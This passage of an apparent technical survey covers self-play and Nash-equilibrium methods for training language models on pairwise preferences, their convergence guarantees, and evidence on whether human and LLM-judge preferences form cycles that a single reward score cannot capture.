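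For a language model, using the average policy from 25 rounds means storing 25 models and picking one at random for each answer. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so 25 of them take up 400 gigabytes. Averaging the models' parameters would save space, but a network with averaged parameters doesn't generally produce the average of the networks' outputs. Munos and colleagues tried this as an approximation. The practical version of Swamy and colleagues' algorithm keeps the single policy that does best on validation data, so their theorem doesn't cover the policy it returns. Much of the later theory is therefore about *last-iterate convergence*, where the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

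### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues get last-iterate convergence by using the KL penalty. Their algorithm is Nash-MD, named after mirror descent, the family of methods that includes multiplicative weights. Each round starts by building a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).

If ητ = 0.1, the mixture's log-probabilities are 90 per cent the current policy's and 10 per cent the reference policy's, up to a constant. The mixture then serves as both the opponent and the starting point for the update:

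π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y beats π_mix)).

Nash-MD's pull towards the reference policy can overcome the drift away from equilibrium. In rock–paper–scissors with η = 1, plain multiplicative weights multiplies a small deviation from equilibrium by about 1.04 each round, while Nash-MD with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy multiplies it by about 0.94, so the policy spirals in towards equilibrium.

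Let π* now be the equilibrium of the penalised game. Munos and colleagues prove that each round satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The factor 1 − ητ is progress towards the equilibrium, and 2η² allows for overshooting. Large steps are useful early on, when there is a long way to go, and small ones later. Setting η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) in round t gives

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

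Halving τ quadruples the number of rounds needed for the same bound. The bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds at τ = 0.1 and about 800,000 at τ = 0.01. It becomes useless as τ approaches zero, as it must, because the unpenalised policy can circle without converging. A smaller τ therefore brings the penalised equilibrium closer to a policy that no rival beats, but weakens the guarantee of reaching that equilibrium.

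The bound is also uninformative early in training. Switching from the equilibrium policy to the reference policy, which carries no penalty, cannot improve the objective, so KL(π* ‖ π_ref) is at most 1/(2τ). Training starts from the reference policy, so when τ = 0.1 the divergence is at most 5 before the first round. Nash-MD's bound is 200 after three rounds and doesn't fall below 5 until about round 160.

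Ordinary mirror descent on the penalised game starts from the same mixture but plays against the current policy. According to Munos and colleagues, Lior Shani and colleagues proved last-iterate convergence for this version in 2024, at a rate that depends on the smallest nonzero probability in the reference policy. Nash-MD's bound doesn't contain this probability, which is tiny for long texts.

Sampling exactly from the mixture is impractical because its normalising constant is a sum over every possible response. Munos and colleagues approximate the mixture one token at a time and train the policy by reinforcement learning, with P(y beats y') − 1/2 − τ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward. They also treat the mixing weight as a separate setting. The policy plays against itself at a weight of 0 and against the reference policy at 1. Weights between 0.125 and 0.375 worked best in their summarisation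 experiment.

### Turning updates into losses

Other algorithms avoid reinforcement learning by fitting the next policy to the update formula. Taking logarithms of multiplicative weights gives

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η · P(y beats π_t) − log Z_t.

If a developer knew the right-hand side, she could train a network to match it by ordinary regression. She can estimate the win rate from samples, but Z_t again involves every possible response.

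*Self-play preference optimisation* (SPPO), from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, replaces log Z_t with η/2. The policy's average win rate against itself is one half, so this is accurate when η is small. In the first round of the rock–paper–scissors example, the true value is 0.504 and the approximation is 0.5. The next policy minimises the average, over responses y from π_t, of

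[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η · (P(y beats π_t) − 1/2)]².

The developer samples K responses per prompt, has a preference model compare them, and uses each response's average win rate as the estimate. Training should raise the probability of responses that win more than half the time and lower the probability of those that win less often. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) prints this loss with only the win-rate term squared. That version would have no minimum, because the policy could always lower the loss by making the sampled responses less probable.

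*Direct Nash optimisation*, which Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of that name, removes Z_t by comparing two responses to the same prompt, as DPO does. Write w_t(y) for P(y beats π_t). The exact update satisfies

(1/η) · [log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π_{t+1}(y')/π_t(y'))] = w_t(y) − w_t(y').

Applying σ to both sides turns them into probabilities, and the developer trains the policy with the cross-entropy loss so that the left-hand probability matches the right-hand one. Rosset and colleagues prove that the procedure converges on average. Unlike the version they analyse, their practical version uses the DPO loss on pairs with a large gap in quality, has GPT-4 judge the responses, and adds GPT-4's own answers to the pool. Any gains could therefore come partly from imitating a stronger model.

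Wu and colleagues criticise such pairwise losses because they allow the better response to become less probable as long as the worse one's probability falls faster, as happened in the SPIN experiments. SPPO instead gives each response its own target, which requires an approximation.

Both methods need an estimate of each response's win rate against the whole policy, which takes many comparisons. *Iterative Nash policy optimisation* (INPO) needs only one vote per pair. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, start from mirror descent on the penalised game:

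π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · w_t(y)).

For two responses, define

h(y, y') = log(π(y)/π(y')) − ητ · log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y')) − (1 − ητ) · log(π_t(y)/π_t(y')).

The exact update makes h(y, y') equal to η · (w_t(y) − w_t(y')). Zhang and colleagues prove that the developer can reach the same policy by sampling pairs from π_t, collecting one vote on each, and minimising the average of

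[h(chosen, rejected) − η/2]².

This is the technique IPO uses, with π_t as the opponent. The proof holds only if the pairs come from π_t, so the developer has to generate new data in every round.

*Online IPO*, from Daniele Calandriello and colleagues, removes the separate rounds. As *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* describes it, the current policy generates pairs continuously while the developer minimises the IPO loss on them, so the opponent changes with the policy. The developer computes the gradient as if the pairs were fixed, leaving out the policy's effect on which pairs it generates. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the equilibrium policy is the only one that this training leaves unchanged.

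Zhang and colleagues prove a convergence rate for INPO as well, bounding KL(π* ‖ π_T) by 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)). Here C = max(1, τB), where B is the largest log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference policy. If every update is exact, B never exceeds 1/τ, so C is 1 and the bound is four times Nash-MD's. B has no such limit when a network only approximates the updates.

SPPO and direct Nash optimisation have no penalty for leaving the original reference policy. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RSPO* that after several rounds the policy may write text on which the preference model is unreliable. They add a penalty to the SPPO loss, and this penalty need not be the usual KL divergence. The theory comes from magnetic mirror descent, in which every update pulls the policy towards the reference policy. The latest policy converges to the penalised equilibrium if the penalty is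 convex enough, the learning rate is no larger than τ, and the training data come from the current policy.

### Faster convergence

The penalty moves the equilibrium away from the policy that no rival beats, so some researchers have tried to do without it. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies *optimistic* multiplicative weights. In each round, the algorithm takes a trial step using win rates against the previous round's trial policy. It then returns to where it started and takes the real step using win rates against the new trial policy, so that the real step anticipates where the opponent is going. With η = 0.9 in rock–paper–scissors, a small deviation from equilibrium shrinks by about 4 per cent a round, while plain multiplicative weights would enlarge it by about 3 per cent.

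Chen and colleagues prove that, after an initial period, the latest policy's error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, which they call linear convergence. They also compare their result with earlier results for algorithms including magnetic preference optimisation, optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO) and extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO), which also evaluates win rates at a trial policy. The table shows how the number of rounds needed grows as the permitted duality gap δ shrinks, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

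| Method | Rounds | Policy that converges | Needs an inner training loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | 1/δ² | Average | No |
| SPPO | 1/δ² | Average | Yes |
| Magnetic preference optimisation | 1/δ² | Latest | Yes |
| ONPO | 1/δ | Average | Yes |
| EGPO | 1/δ | Latest | No |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | log(1/δ) | Latest | No |

The result in the last row requires a *full-support* equilibrium, one that gives every response a positive probability. Rock–paper–scissors has one, but language almost certainly doesn't, because every possible response would have to tie exactly with the equilibrium policy. A page of random characters would have to win half its comparisons against that policy, and no response could be a Condorcet winner.

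The constants are also very large. Chen and colleagues' bound on the initial period contains the factor N²/ε⁶, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium policy. Since ε is at most 1/N, this factor is at least N⁸, or 10²⁴ for a thousand responses. They think their bounds are loose, and the algorithm converged linearly in all their small random games with ten options, including a kind in which the full-support condition can fail. So the algorithm may not need this condition, even though the proof does. But other researchers have shown that the latest policy of a broad class of methods, including this one, can converge arbitrarily slowly even when each player has only two options.

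### How many comparisons learning takes

These rates are measured in rounds, and most were derived assuming that the algorithm can look up exact win rates, but a developer has to estimate them from votes. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) examine how much harder it is to learn from votes than from rewards.

If people's choices come from a reward, learning from preferences is not much harder than learning from rewards. Wang and colleagues place an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the human labellers. The interface keeps every reward function that is consistent with the votes so far. When the algorithm requests the reward for an attempt, the interface returns a value without asking the labellers if these functions all assign roughly the same one. Otherwise, people compare the attempt with a fixed baseline several times,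 and the interface converts the win rate into a reward. The algorithm needs no more attempts than it would with true rewards, and the number of votes depends on how complicated the reward is, not on how long training lasts.

The number of votes also contains the factor 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. The logistic curve is nearly flat when one response almost always wins, so this factor is nearly 500 million if reward gaps can reach 10. Wang and colleagues also prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the curve is unknown or has no minimum slope. If people always chose the better response, for example, their votes would rank the responses but not show whether a risky policy's successes outweigh its failures.

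When there is no reward, Wang and colleagues reduce the problem to a game in which each player acts in a separate copy of the environment and a vote between the two outcomes decides the winner. If people judge only the final states, each player can run an existing algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary chooses. For small environments, the best guarantees they cite multiply the number of attempts needed in the reward-based case by the number of states. In text generation, every partial response is a different state, so that factor would be enormous. Their more general results replace the number of states with measures of how complex the preferences and environment are.

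For language models with a KL penalty, *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* analyses both fixed datasets and repeated data collection. With a fixed dataset, its method considers every preference model that fits the votes reasonably well and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across them. The error scales as √(C/n), where n is the number of votes and C is larger when the data give poorer coverage of comparisons between the equilibrium policy and every possible rival. C is likely to be huge. In one of Anthropic's training runs, the trained policy's responses were on average more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times as probable under that policy as under the original one.

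The alternative is to collect new votes during training. In each round, a main policy plays the equilibrium of the current preference model, while a second policy, the *enhancer*, looks for responses on which the preference model's predictions are most uncertain. The number of votes needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε². The proof assumes a finite list of candidate preference models that includes the true one, and a procedure that computes each model's equilibrium exactly. The experiments use online IPO for the equilibrium and a best-of-n tournament for the enhancer, neither of which meets the theorem's requirements.

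Simpler algorithms have no enhancer and compare only responses written by the current policy. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can fail badly. It constructs a problem in which INPO makes no useful progress until it has collected on the order of e^(1/(4τ)) samples, which is about 12 at τ = 0.1 and 70 billion at τ = 0.01. If the policy almost never writes an informative response, that response gets almost no votes, so training doesn't make it more likely. INPO did improve the model in the paper's own runs at τ = 0.0025, where the bound is on the order of e¹⁰⁰ samples, so typical prompts can't resemble the constructed problem. The risk is greater on prompts whose best answers the reference policy almost never writes.

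Nan and colleagues' algorithm adds an explorer policy, used to collect comparisons that earlier data leave uncertain, and a term that keeps each new policy close to the last. It removes the exponential dependence on 1/τ, and the total shortfall over T rounds grows only as √T. A second version reduces this growth to log T but has to solve a game exactly in every round. Even the first version needs on the order of t³ comparisons in round t, or about a million in round 100. When they train a language model, Nan and colleagues replace the explorer with an approximation that needs less computation, so the theorem doesn't cover that version.

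### Conversations with several turns

The same theory extends to conversations in which people compare complete dialogues. A reply that looks worse in isolation, such as a clarifying question, may lead to a better conversation. Swamy and colleagues run a separate copy of multiplicative weights for every possible conversation history. Each copy adjusts the probability of each next reply according to how often the complete dialogues that include it win. With H turns, the error bound becomes 8H·√(log N / T), where N is now the number of possible replies at each turn. A ten-turn conversation therefore needs a hundred times as many rounds as a single reply for the same bound.

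Storing a separate learner for every history is impractical, so the practical algorithm uses one network and divides the final share of wins equally among the steps. Swamy and colleagues prove that this division doesn't change which policies are optimal for that reward, but the algorithm still has to learn which turn affected the outcome. Shani and colleagues' result on last-iterate convergence also covers conversations with several turns.

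### From tables to neural networks

Most of these proofs treat a policy as a table with one adjustable probability for each response. A network can't change one response's probability without affecting others, so it may be unable to represent the exact update. Nan and colleagues assume that it almost always can. The theorems also assume that the inner training loops bring each loss to its minimum. In Chen and colleagues' games, which had at most 100 options, SPPO, magnetic preference optimisation and ONPO failed to converge when each round had only ten steps of inner training. Chen and colleagues did not have the resources to test their own method on a language model.

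Developers also stop training long before the guarantees apply. Zhang and colleagues trained INPO for three rounds, as did Nan and colleagues. Three rounds can greatly improve a model, but the theorems don't show that its policy is then near an equilibrium. A developer could test this by training a new policy specifically to beat the finished one. If the new policy won 70 per cent of the comparisons, the finished policy would be far from an unpenalised equilibrium. A 51 per cent win rate wouldn't show that it was close, because the training might have failed to find a stronger opponent.

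Even a self-play algorithm that converges perfectly reaches the equilibrium only for the preferences it was trained on, whatever their source. Wu and colleagues used PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, to train language models with seven and eight billion. A policy that no other policy beats according to PairRM may still lose when people judge the responses.

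## Whether human preferences fit a single score

If one score per response explained people's choices, a developer would gain little from fitting a preference model and solving a game. Critics of scores often call human preferences intransitive, but they can mean three things. One person's preferences may be cyclic, a group's combined preferences may form a cycle even though each member's are consistent, or the Bradley–Terry model may give the wrong percentages for preferences that contain no cycle. Evidence for one claim may provide little support for the others.

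### A small example of each

A person can have cyclic preferences if she weighs several qualities at once, for example by picking whichever answer is better on at least two of accuracy, brevity and tone.

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Middle | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Middle |

A person might prefer response A to B for its accuracy and brevity, B to C for its accuracy and tone, and C to A for its brevity and tone. No single score can represent these preferences, even if the person compares the responses carefully.

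A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if a score describes each member's preferences perfectly. In the earlier example of three equal groups with rotated rankings (ABC, BCA and CAB), two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

The Bradley–Terry model can also fail when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose B is a copy of A with one spelling mistake, and C is a completely different answer that is about as popular. People prefer A to B 99 per cent of the time, B to C 51 per cent and A to C 52 per cent. The majorities rank A above B above C, but Bradley–Terry multiplies the odds from the first two comparisons and predicts that A beats C 99 per cent of the time. Replacing σ with another increasing curve would not help. B scores higher than C, so A's lead over C is at least as large as its lead over B, and A would still have to beat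 C at least 99 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this requirement *strong stochastic transitivity*: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits preferences into a linear part, which scores can represent, and a cyclic part. It points out that preferences with a cyclic part can still be transitive. In the earlier example, A beats B 60 per cent of the time, B beats C 70 per cent and A beats C 65 per cent. These preferences are transitive, but they have a cyclic part. The log-odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 0.62, and scores would require the first two to add up to the third. Subtracting 0.21 from each of the first two and adding it to the third gives the linear part, 0.19, 0.64 and 0.83, which does add up. The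 cyclic part, 0.21, would have to be about four times as large before a majority preferred C to A.

### How likely cycles are in theory

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, some reward puts every pair in the order the majority prefers if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. A cycle rules out such a reward because the reward would have to fall at every step around the cycle and still return to its starting value. The result concerns only the order of responses, so a reward that orders every pair correctly can still get the size of every majority wrong.

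Checking for cycles of three is enough to detect any cycle. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle if C beats A, and A, C and D form one if A beats C.

With three responses there are six possible rankings. Liu and colleagues simulated populations in which every mix of these rankings was equally likely, and about 6 per cent of the mixes were cyclic. They also prove that, with at least three labellers and n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

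1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A rough calculation shows why it rises so quickly. If three labellers each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations are cyclic, or 5.6 per cent. A hundred responses contain 33 separate groups of three, and the chance that none of these is cyclic is only 15 per cent. With 300 responses it is 0.3 per cent. But the expected share of cyclic triples is still 5.6 per cent, however many responses there are, so a reward could agree with most majorities even when a cycle is almost certain to exist somewhere.

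Liu and colleagues assume that every labeller has a strict ranking of all the responses, so no individual labeller's preferences can be cyclic. They consider two ways labellers might form these rankings. Under *impartial culture*, each labeller independently draws a ranking at random from all the possible ones. Under the *Luce model*, each response has a weight, and a labeller builds a ranking from the top down, choosing the next response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between fixed bounds as the number of responses grows.

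The Luce model is a strange basis for an argument against rewards, because it implies that a labeller ranks y above y' with probability λ/(λ + λ'), where λ and λ' are their weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model with r = log λ, so a reward model describes the population perfectly. The cycles appear because a small panel of labellers is an imperfect sample of that population. For example, with weights of 4, 2 and 1, three randomly drawn labellers form a cycle 2.5 per cent of the time, and the rate falls towards zero as the panel grows. Under impartial culture, the whole population is tied on every pair, so the cycles also come from sampling. The theorem of Liu and colleagues shows only that the majority votes of small panels are often cyclic, which does not support their conclusion that rewards almost certainly cannot capture human preferences.

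The same objection applies to their result on the equilibrium policy, which must randomise exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the probability that n responses include a Condorcet winner shrinks like n^(−1/2) with three labellers, n^(−2/3) with five and 1/n with any even number. With three labellers, having a hundred times as many responses makes a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely. In the whole population, though, the response with the largest weight beats all the others, and the equilibrium policy always produces it.

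Real populations could still have cycles for reasons that these models leave out, such as groups with opposed tastes. If responses differ only in length, and each person prefers whichever is closer to her ideal length, majorities cannot form a cycle, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. Cycles become possible when people disagree about both length and tone. The bounds on the weights are more plausible for a hundred poems from one model than for a hundred answers to an arithmetic problem, where correct answers should beat wrong ones almost every time. Liu and colleagues cite a real cycle, but it was found among voters rather than people judging model responses.

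### What data from people can show

We found no measurement of how often people's judgments of model responses form cycles. Most preference datasets can't be used to measure this because they compare each response only once, while detecting a cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt and a separate judgment on each pair. InstructGPT's labellers ranked several responses at a time, but one person's ranking cannot contain a cycle.

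Even very large datasets have this problem. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. More than 90% come from a dataset of Reddit and Stack Exchange posts, which counts one comment as better than another if it was posted later but has a higher score. These preferences can never form a cycle, because the preferred comment always has the higher score.

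There is more evidence that individuals are inconsistent in other ways. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people often answer annotation questions without having a real opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Its experiments use PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harm. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points. The inconsistency was also biased in one direction, so averaging over more annotators of the same kind would not remove the bias. Reward models and preference models would both learn it. These results don't show that anyone has cyclic preferences.

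### Cycles in judges' verdicts

Cycles are much easier to measure in language-model judges, which can compare every pair. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took models three at a time and had two judges compare their answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results to reduce the effect of position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because it comes first or second. Jahan and colleagues measured cycles in three newer judges' verdicts on long answers.

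| Judge | Answers | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 4.0 to 8.5 per cent |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 20.9 to 22.9 per cent |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7 per cent |
| Llama-4 | Long answers | 12.2 per cent |
| Gemini-2.5 | Long answers | 15.3 per cent |
| Coin flips | Any | 25 per cent |

The last row is a useful comparison. Three coin flips have eight possible outcomes, and two of them are cycles, so random verdicts would form a cycle a quarter of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than that. The order of the two responses affected its verdicts on more than 96 per cent of instructions.

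GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often (8.5 per cent) when all three models were about equally good, and least often (4.0 per cent) when the best was much better than the worst. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was instead lowest when the three models were similar. Xu and colleagues found that cycles became more common as position bias increased, but some still occurred on instructions where the order of the answers never changed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced position bias but produced more cycles, so position bias can't be the only cause.

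The cycles largely disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions, and no three of the 20 models formed a cycle in their overall win rates. The remaining departures from Bradley–Terry were small. For example, GPT-4-Turbo won 50 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68 per cent of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo beats Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, and it actually won 72 per cent. Ranking the models by Bradley–Terry scores, fitted to a tournament between all 20, also matched human voters' ranking more closely than ranking them by win rate against a single opponent. But models are easier to fit with single scores than individual responses are, because a model's results average over many instructions.

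A judge that produces fewer cycles is not necessarily much more accurate. In Jahan and colleagues' data, Gemini-2.5 produced three times as many cycles as GPT-4o but agreed with the human preference almost as often, 68.3 per cent of the time compared with 69.4 per cent. Logistic regression on the differences between two answers' ratings for nine qualities, including completeness and coherence, also reached 68.3 per cent. This regression is a Bradley–Terry model with a very simple score, so it cannot produce a cycle.

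*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure of 68 per cent for Qwen2.5-Max, but on a different measure, the share of responses that belong to at least one loop of preferences. It treats a verdict that changes with the order of presentation as a tie. A single unusual verdict can put many responses in a loop. Suppose a judge ranks 14 responses consistently, except that it prefers the lowest-ranked to the highest-ranked. All 14 then belong to a loop, but only 12 of the 364 triples, or 3.3 per cent, are cyclic.

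### Several orderings in one model

A single judge's preferences could form cycles for the same reason a group's can, because they combine several consistent orderings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether a model that seems inconsistent is switching between such orderings. They asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items from lists of 50. Depending on the list, the models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger US city or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared repeatedly, in both orders and in four wordings.

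Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity and compared this with the shortfall that sampling noise would produce if a single score explained the choices. The test allowed any curve relating score gaps to choice probabilities. It rejected a single score in nearly every case, and the violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

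This is good evidence against a single score with independent noise, but it doesn't show how common majority cycles are. The earlier example with 60, 70 and 65 per cent would also fail the test, even though it has no cycle. Some violations were cycles, though. The model gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

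Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores. Under the mixture, each choice follows one set of scores, selected at random, with some chance of a random answer instead. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, and the gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

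However, a mixture of several orderings does not explain all the results. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture reduced to essentially one ordering, even though the test had rejected a single score almost everywhere. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

Several orderings can also reflect confusion about facts rather than several sets of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and forty-first in its main one. A developer would want to correct this confusion rather than represent it faithfully.

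The same method found three orderings in human answers to the moral dilemmas. One, with a weight of 59 per cent, favoured saving children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 per cent, favoured saving doctors and executives instead. The third had no clear interpretation. Disagreement of this kind can produce a cycle in a group's preferences even when each person is consistent. But the weights describe comparisons, so they don't show whether each person kept to one ordering or switched between them.

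### Whether preference models predict choices better

The *general preference model* of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, can represent cycles without a separate evaluation for every pair of responses. It turns each response into a short list of numbers and computes every pairwise preference from these lists. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle at an angle θ, and the log-odds that y beats y' are

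λ · sin(θ' − θ),

where λ depends on the prompt. Each response beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. Three responses spaced evenly around the circle therefore form a cycle, while responses on a short arc behave almost as if the angle were a score. Longer lists combine several circles.

Zhang and colleagues trained general preference models and Bradley–Terry reward models on the same 80,000 or so comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model as the base, the preference model averaged 82.3 per cent and the reward model 74.9 per cent. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the averages were 91.9 and 90.6 per cent. The preference model scores are the best from four sizes of the list of numbers that represents each response, but all four sizes beat the reward model with both base models.

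The ability to represent cycles can't directly explain these gains, because RewardBench tests one pair at a time, and any collection of separate pairs can be ordered correctly with single scores. The advantage must come from how the models learn or generalise, and it is much smaller for the stronger base model. On the safety questions, the smaller Gemma general preference models did slightly worse than the reward model.

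Zhang and colleagues also built datasets containing cycles by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next, for example from honesty to helpfulness. The general preference model predicted every choice correctly, while the reward model's accuracy ranged from 50 to 63 per cent. They liken the reward model's results to random guessing, but a single score can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the highest accuracy it could have reached was 67 per cent. The experiment shows that the general preference model can learn cycles among responses it has seen in training, but it is not evidence that people's preferences contain cycles.

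The circle has a weakness of its own. A cycle goes all the way round it, so no point is less than half a turn behind every response in the cycle. The simplest general preference model therefore cannot represent a response that beats all the members of a cycle, such as a correct answer compared with three wrong ones. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer lists help, but that for any fixed length there is some cycle for which the problem remains. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward gap to the circular term:

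log-odds = r(y) − r(y') + circular term.

This is the same division into linear and cyclic parts as before, and a large enough r lets one response beat every response in a cycle. The hybrid beat both simpler models on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, by 1.23 per cent with a small Gemma model. Huang and colleagues highlight its results on questions with several equally good answers, so the benefit may come more from handling ties than from handling cycles.

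Language-model judges allow a similar comparison, because the same model can score responses separately or compare them directly. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested four models both ways in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. The table gives the highest accuracy for each approach, in per cent, across several ways of prompting the judge and reading its output. The MT-Bench results include only pairs on which the human judges were unanimous.

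| Judge | RewardBench, scored separately | RewardBench, compared | MT-Bench, scored separately | MT-Bench, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 90.5 | 83.6 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 80.4 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2 | 71.0 | 81.6 | 80.9 |

Comparing responses directly helped GPT-4o on both tests, but the smaller models had mixed results. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge has to be fairly strong to benefit from seeing both responses. Separate scores also lose information when they are too coarse. When GPT-4o gave each response its most likely score from 1 to 9, 17 per cent of RewardBench pairs were tied. Averaging all nine scores, weighted by the probability GPT-4o assigned to each, picked the right response in 72 per cent of those ties.

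A preference model's flexibility is also a disadvantage when data are scarce. Formenti and colleagues consider K responses with the same number of votes on every pair. If a single score explains the preferences, a reward model can estimate a response's score from all the votes involving that response, while an unrestricted preference model can estimate each preference only from the votes on that pair. With ten responses and equally noisy votes, pooling the votes reduces the variance of the estimated gap between two responses by a factor of five. Neural preference models also share information between similar pairs, so the difference is probably smaller in practice. But a preference model may still need considerably more data before the benefit of representing cycles outweighs this disadvantage.

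### Noise, near-ties and real cycles

Defenders of scores reply that most observed cycles are mistakes. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) found that removing cycles from judges' preferences improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and concludes that most of the cycles were noise. Yu and colleagues also removed verdicts that caused cycles, about a fifth of their training data. A judge trained on the rest placed 50.5 per cent of responses in cycles, compared with 64.3 per cent for one trained on all the data, and agreed with people 0.6 per cent more often. These results suggest that many cyclic verdicts are uninformative. They are weaker evidence that every cycle is a mistake, because removing contradictory data can make training easier even if some of the contradictions reflect what people think.

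Some developers routinely remove cycles. The pipeline behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats Bradley–Terry as a smooth approximation to partly intransitive preferences. It collects more labels where the current reward model has trouble ranking responses, which tends to happen with near-ties, local cycles or misleading correlations. If the new labels form a cycle that contradicts a trusted reward model, the developers correct them or give them less weight. This probably removes many errors, but it would also remove genuine cycles, so the cleaned dataset can't show how common they are.

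Noise can produce many cycles even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right. Suppose A beats B and B beats C with the same probability, and people vote once on each of the three pairs. If that probability is 60 per cent, the votes form a cycle 22 per cent of the time. The rate falls to 7.5 per cent at 80 per cent and 2 per cent at 90 per cent. A raw cycle rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how close the responses' scores are. Near-ties would also explain why GPT-4-Turbo was less consistent when the models were similar. They explain Chawla and colleagues' results less convincingly, because that test already allows for independent noise around a single score.

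If two-thirds of voters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, there may be three groups with consistent rankings, or everyone may have the same weakly cyclic preferences. Both cases would produce the same votes if each person judged only one pair, so collecting more such votes would not show where the cycle comes from. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a general result of this kind: when annotators differ, pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the mix of preferences among them, and a developer needs rankings of at least three responses.

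A ranking cannot reveal a cycle within one person's preferences, so the best data would have each person compare all three pairs of responses separately, in random order and mixed with other questions. If individuals are mostly consistent but the majority preference is cyclic, the cycle comes from disagreement between people. If many individuals make cyclic choices, some of them should repeat the task weeks later. A repeated cycle would suggest a stable way of weighing accuracy against brevity and tone, since random mistakes would rarely produce the same cycle twice.

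If 100 people compare all three pairs in each triple, a 60 per cent majority is two standard errors from an even split. Testing 200 triples would take 60,000 votes, less than a tenth of the 700,000 labelled pairs used to train the LLaMA3-8B preference model described earlier. A second group of people would have to confirm any cycles, because the triples that look most cyclic in noisy data look that way partly by chance. Detecting majorities of 53 per cent would take more than a thousand votes per pair, but a developer has less reason to care about cycles that weak, since whichever response she chooses loses to its strongest rival only 53 per cent of the time.

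## Which policy serves people who disagree

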